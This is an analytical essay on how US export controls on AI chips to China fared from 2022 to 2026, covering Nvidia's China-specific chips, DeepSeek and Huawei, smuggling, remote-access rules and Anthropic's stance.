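Clark had not made a forecast of this kind, but in a long comment under the post, the pseudonymous writer Gwern predicted that Chinese AI research would "stagnate at present Chinchilla-level runs". Chinchilla was a model that Google's laboratory DeepMind had trained earlier that year. It had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion word fragments, which took roughly twice as much arithmetic as training GLM-130B.

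That forecast was too pessimistic about what the rule still allowed. A Chinese company could have assembled 4,600 A800s, six times as many chips as the GLM-130B team used, and stayed below the supercomputer limit. At the same efficiency, that cluster could have done ten times the arithmetic of the GLM-130B run, or about five times that of Chinchilla, in a little over three months. The A800's slower links would have lengthened the run, and money or engineering skill might have been a tighter limit, but the 2022 rule alone did not hold Chinese models at the size of Chinchilla.

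Gwern also feared war. If China could no longer get advanced chips from TSMC, it would lose less by attacking Taiwan and might gain by destroying factories its rivals depended on. TSMC could still make many chips for Chinese buyers, so China had more to lose than Gwern suggested. Stephen Clare was more cautious in *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, which he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as poppinfresh (2022). He thought that separating the two economies could make conflict more likely by reducing what each side would lose from it. But if the most dangerous moment comes when one power overtakes another, delaying China's rise might postpone that moment. He did not know which effect was larger, or whether the delay to Chinese AI would last years or decades. He also asked whether the dispute would damage cooperation on pandemics and climate change.

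Rasser and Wolf's article in Lawfare, published in December, seven weeks after Clark's item, dealt with timing. Wolf ran export administration at the Commerce Department until 2017 and by then worked as a lawyer. ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*, an interview from the days after the rule, notes that he represented many of the companies the rule affected.

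The case for waiting is based on the growth of training runs. Rasser and Wolf cite a trend in which the compute for a model's final training run doubles about every ten months. If that continued for five years, the largest runs would need 64 times as much, and a country that lost access to chips then would fall much further behind than one that lost it in 2022. They reply that nobody can forecast the right moment, particularly when China conceals its progress, and that researchers may find methods that need less compute. Chinese companies could also rent compute abroad. Neither the American controls nor those of any ally prohibited this unless the seller knew the service was for weapons of mass destruction.

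The point about methods that need less computing power favours acting early, since it implies that chips may matter less later. But Chinese companies could already rent computing power in 2022, and every one that did weakened the controls that Rasser and Wolf were defending, so the point about renting does not help their case.

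## How the newsletter's judgements fared, November 2022 to December 2026

BIS took a year to close the gap that Nvidia had used to sell the A800. Nvidia meanwhile made the H800, a version of the H100 for China that kept its arithmetic speed but had slower links to other chips. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), the Commerce Department realised its mistake a month after the October 2022 rule but did not ban the H800 until October 2023.

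The revised rule dropped the interconnect limit. A chip with an arithmetic score of 4,800 or more now needed a licence however slowly it exchanged data with other chips, so the A800 needed one. BIS also set a lower limit for chips that fit a lot of arithmetic into a small area, since buyers could otherwise have combined many smaller chips. Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay under the new limits. RAND puts the H100's computing performance at 6.7 times the H20's.

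### Training without fast links

In March 2023, while the interconnect limit was still in force, Clark described in *Import AI 320* a way of training that hardly needs fast links. The start-up Together had made OpenChatKit, an open-source imitation of ChatGPT, by fine-tuning a finished model (training it further on a smaller set of examples) on computers scattered across the internet. Together compressed the messages between machines, cutting the traffic from 172 terabytes to 1.95. Machines on one-gigabit connections then ran at 93.2% of the speed they would have reached on a data-centre network a hundred times faster.

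Clark thought this "seems to make governance of AI models harder", because rules are harder to apply to scattered computers than to a single data centre. His point applied directly to the chip controls, though he didn't mention them in the item. BIS was using link speed to decide which chips to restrict, and Together had shown that software could make up for slow links, at least in fine-tuning.

In late 2024, *Import AI 387* covered Prime Intellect, a start-up that was training a 10-billion-parameter model from scratch on computers in many places. Clark wrote that much of AI policy is based on the assumption that governments can control the most advanced models by monitoring large central clusters. If distributed training worked, he wrote, a country under export controls could pool older chips for an "(economically suboptimal) frontier training run". He added that the largest models were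 by then about fifty times bigger than Prime Intellect's.

With that argument, he went further than in anything he had written about the controls in 2022, because he identified a way they could fail. So far, though, Chinese laboratories have had easier ways to get computing power.

### Where DeepSeek and Huawei got their chips

The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Within a week its iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, and governments were asking whether the controls had failed.

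DeepSeek said it had trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on H800s. It reported that V3 used 37 billion parameters for each word fragment and learned from 14.8 trillion fragments, so training it took between five and six times as much computation as training Chinchilla. Gwern's forecast that Chinese research would stagnate at Chinchilla's level had therefore failed in little more than two years, and DeepSeek had used chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rule. The Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* agrees that the sale of DeepSeek's chips was legal, but says DeepSeek's cluster probably breached the separate limit on supercomputers.

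In 2022 Allen argued that no foreign factory could make AI chips for China without risking its access to American machines, but TSMC did make them. RAND cites reports from October 2024 that TSMC had produced at least hundreds of thousands of restricted dies, the pieces of silicon at the heart of a chip, for Huawei. The Institute for Progress puts TSMC's total for Chinese AI companies at more than three million dies, only some of them in violation of US rules. It also says Huawei stockpiled dies and high-bandwidth memory before controls on them took effect. The threat of losing American machines does little to deter a factory that doesn't know who its real customer is, and AEI, a Washington think tank, wrote in early 2025 that Huawei was getting advanced chips through intermediaries.

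BIS dealt with both problems late. In December 2024 it restricted high-bandwidth memory, which the 2022 rule had not covered, and in January 2025 it required chip factories to check their customers. A factory must now presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted AI chip unless it can show otherwise. That January the Biden administration also issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips in about 150 "middle-tier" countries. National Law Review's *US AI Export Controls and Strategic Shifts Under Trump Administration* notes that many people took the Diffusion Rule as an admission that China was getting the technology through third parties. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

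### From the H20 to the H200

The new administration was less consistent about direct sales. It halted exports of the H20 in April 2025, then allowed them again three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much faster chip, if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. BIS added the change to its rules in January 2026 (ABC News 2026, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*).

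| Period | Fastest Nvidia AI chip that US rules opened to Chinese buyers |
|---|---|
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800, later H800 |
| Late 2023 to April 2025 | H20 |
| April to July 2025 | None at the H20's level |
| July 2025 to January 2026 | H20 |
| Since January 2026 | H200, case by case |

Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain barred from sale to China, but the H200 is about three times as fast at arithmetic as the A100, which Washington barred in 2022. Allen had expected the administration to keep the limit fixed while chips elsewhere improved. From late 2023, the limit on the computing speed of chips sold directly to China did stay fixed, until a different president made an exception for the H200.

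The 25% is an import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the chips pass through the United States on their way to China. Exporters must also identify certain foreign customers who will use the chips remotely, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

Few of these chips have reached mainland China, and by 2026 Beijing was the main reason. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The first deliveries under Chinese import licences followed in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

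Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive did not explain why. The same article carries a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve imports on that scale. If the quarter's sales had included all of those chips, they would have sold for an average of $4,000 each, a fraction of what an H200 costs. Either most of them were not part of the quarter's sales, or the count is too high.

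### Smuggling and rented chips

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that he said Nvidia can lose track of where its chips end up because it sells them to computer makers, who build them into servers and sell those to data centres.

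The hearing centred on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US investigators suspect of diverting top Nvidia chips to China. Huang said Nvidia became suspicious during a site visit when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia staff inspect servers still in their boxes, and Nvidia's general counsel then put the company on a no-ship list. Megaspeed and Nvidia deny wrongdoing, and EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) noted the day before the hearing that nobody had established any diversion. If investigators are right, the case resembles Allen's 2022 scenario, in which data centres outside China buy chips legally and pass some on.

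Chinese companies could also use chips abroad without bringing them into China. Rasser and Wolf pointed this out in December 2022, but BIS did not act on it until 19 November 2026. Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined score of 12 million, on the same scale as the chip limit. About 2,400 A100s would reach it, three times the number that trained GLM-130B. Data centres already providing such services have 90 days to get a licence. BIS also extended the licence requirement for the chips themselves to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of diversion.

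The rule counts data centres together if operators have networked them to work as one. This partly addresses the problem Clark raised in 2024, that developers might assemble a frontier cluster from many small ones. But the rule covers companies that rent out computing power, so it would do little about a laboratory inside China that linked its own older chips.

Congress may impose more controls on chip exports. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling into China* (2026) lists two bipartisan bills that would do so, the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act.

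### "Be prepared"

The response Clark had predicted began in 2023, when China imposed the Micron ban in May and started requiring licences for gallium and germanium exports in August. On 3 December 2024, the day after BIS issued its update on memory and chipmaking tools, China banned exports of both metals to the United States.

In October 2025 China announced controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, that would also cover some goods made abroad with Chinese materials or technology. The controls closely resembled the American foreign direct product rule. China suspended them after Trump and Xi Jinping met later that month. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts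 technology that Chinese developers have already made public.

Clark and Allen did not foresee Beijing's restrictions on the H200. Both wrote as though China would buy every good American chip it could get. In 2026 Chinese companies were short of computing power and Washington was willing to sell, but Beijing held back imports to give domestic chipmakers customers. Clark had come closer to anticipating this in his 2020 chiplomacy essay, where he considered what would happen if China invested heavily in its own technology.

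He saw signs of that in 2024. In *Import AI 386*, he covered HiFloat8, a format Huawei had designed for storing numbers in eight bits during training. Shorter numbers save time and memory, and HiFloat8 did somewhat better than existing formats in a few tests. Clark was more interested in why Huawei had designed its own format. He took it as a sign that Chinese companies were trying to make their technology independent at every level, from the chip upwards.

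### Whether the controls destroyed anything

Clark summarised the controls as designed to destroy China's chip industry, and they have not done so. SMIC's 14-nanometre line was one of the targets Allen named in 2022. Within a year, Huawei was selling a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. But AEI cites a *Financial Times* report that SMIC's advanced chips cost 50% more than TSMC's and are of lower quality.

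Chinese AI chips have also gained the customers they lacked. Nvidia dominated the Chinese market in 2022, but by August 2026, according to James, domestic chips had cornered it. Critics of the August 2022 letters had predicted this, while Allen expected the controls on factories and tools to prevent it. Huang now makes the same argument as the critics in Congress. EconoTimes quotes his warning that American restrictions could leave Huawei with a protected market to grow in.

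Huang has an obvious interest in saying so, and the rise of Huawei's chips is weaker evidence for his argument than it looks. Some of the chips contained TSMC dies and stockpiled memory, so they do not show what Chinese factories can do alone. The controls failed to keep those parts from Huawei, but they may still have held back SMIC, which has to make advanced chips without the newest machines.

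The bet that American chips are better than Chinese ones still looks sound. In September 2025 Huawei announced that its Ascend 950, planned for 2026, would perform 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That gives it a score of 8,000, about half that of the H200, which Nvidia announced in 2023. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January 2026 that the United States was "many years ahead of China" in chipmaking ability, according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026). But 8,000 is also well above the limit BIS set in 2022. Going by the announced specifications, Huawei can now offer Chinese buyers a faster chip than the A100, which the rule was written to keep from them.

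### Chinese models, a few months behind

In July 2025 the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model that anyone could download. In *Import AI 421*, Clark called it the best open-weight model in the world, much as he had described GLM-130B three years earlier. Kimi K2 scored 65.8 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, against 72.5 for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus. Clark judged Kimi K2 to be a few months behind the best American models, as DeepSeek's had been. He expected policymakers to be alarmed, but he was not alarmed himself.

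A year later Moonshot's Kimi K3 rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). The best Chinese open-weight models are still some months behind the strongest American ones. In 2022, when Chinese laboratories were about a year behind, Clark called them fast followers. So four years of controls have not visibly widened the gap.

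Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may even have sped up China's progress, because engineers with few chips learned to use them more efficiently. DeepSeek is the best example. However, efficient methods help anyone who adopts them, and American laboratories can apply them to far more chips.

Defenders of the controls think comparing individual models is the wrong test. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* argues that the policy is meant to limit China's total computing power for training, and that it took full effect only in October 2023. A country with fewer chips can still train one excellent model, but it can run fewer experiments and serve fewer users. Moonshot's difficulties after releasing Kimi K2 fit that account. The company admitted that the model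 was very slow, blamed heavy traffic and the model's size, and said it was buying more machines. RAND argues that if BIS had banned the H800 earlier, DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on H20s.

The defenders better explain the period up to 2025, when China's leading laboratory was using chips that an effective rule would have blocked. A stricter rule might still not have left China far behind, because Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad or train their models on the outputs of American models. The evidence from 2026 onward is harder to interpret, since a Chinese laboratory that lacks H200s may lack them because of its own government.

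The bet on future capabilities has fared best. Most of the language researchers in the survey Clark covered in 2022 were sceptical of scaling. By July 2025 Claude 4 Opus was solving nearly three quarters of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified. Clark also reported in *Import AI 420* that the start-up XBOW's AI system for finding security flaws had reached the top of the US ranking on HackerOne, where it competed with thousands of human researchers. Developers changed how they trained models as well as their size, but all of this took enormous numbers of chips.

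Official language has changed too. In 2022 BIS justified the controls mainly by what the Chinese military and police were already doing with computing. Its statement on the November 2026 rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), refers to "super intelligence (SI) chips". The policy's language now reflects the belief Clark tentatively attributed to officials in 2022, though that doesn't prove they held it then.

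### Anthropic's position and its interests

*Import AI 421* also contains Clark's clearest endorsement of compute governance. He was discussing a paper on what governments would need to halt AI development, by MIRI, an institute whose leaders think superintelligence would probably kill everyone. The paper's proposals include tracking chip shipments, building location tracking into hardware and restricting the equipment that chip factories need. Clark wrote that society "should definitely have the ability" to slow or stop a technology, though he did not say that governments should use that ability. MIRI's proposals overlap with export controls, but MIRI wants them to restrain every developer, including American ones.

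Anthropic, the company Clark co-founded, has been much more direct about China. In January 2025 its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that DeepSeek's success made export controls "even more existentially important", in an essay reposted as *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*. A year later he told Bloomberg that selling H200s to China was "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). In a policy statement Anthropic published in July 2026, he opposed selling China any powerful chips or chipmaking equipment and called for a crackdown on smuggling.

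Amodei wrote that statement during an argument over whether Washington should ban open-weight models like Kimi K3, and some people believed that Anthropic wanted a ban. A ban would protect companies that charge for access to their models from rivals that give theirs away. Amodei acknowledged this but said that protection from competition "has never been my goal". Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports his view that a ban would not address his most serious security concerns.

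The same suspicion applies to chip controls, which Amodei does support. If Moonshot cannot get enough chips, it will find it harder to compete with Anthropic, whatever his reasons. But Nvidia is a major investor in Anthropic, and Amodei is asking the government to stop Nvidia from selling to one of the world's largest markets.

Clark has the same interest as Amodei. In his item on Kimi K2, he compared Moonshot's model mainly with Anthropic's and judged how far behind China was, but did not mention that he had co-founded Anthropic. Regular readers would have known, since he had referred to his job in other issues.
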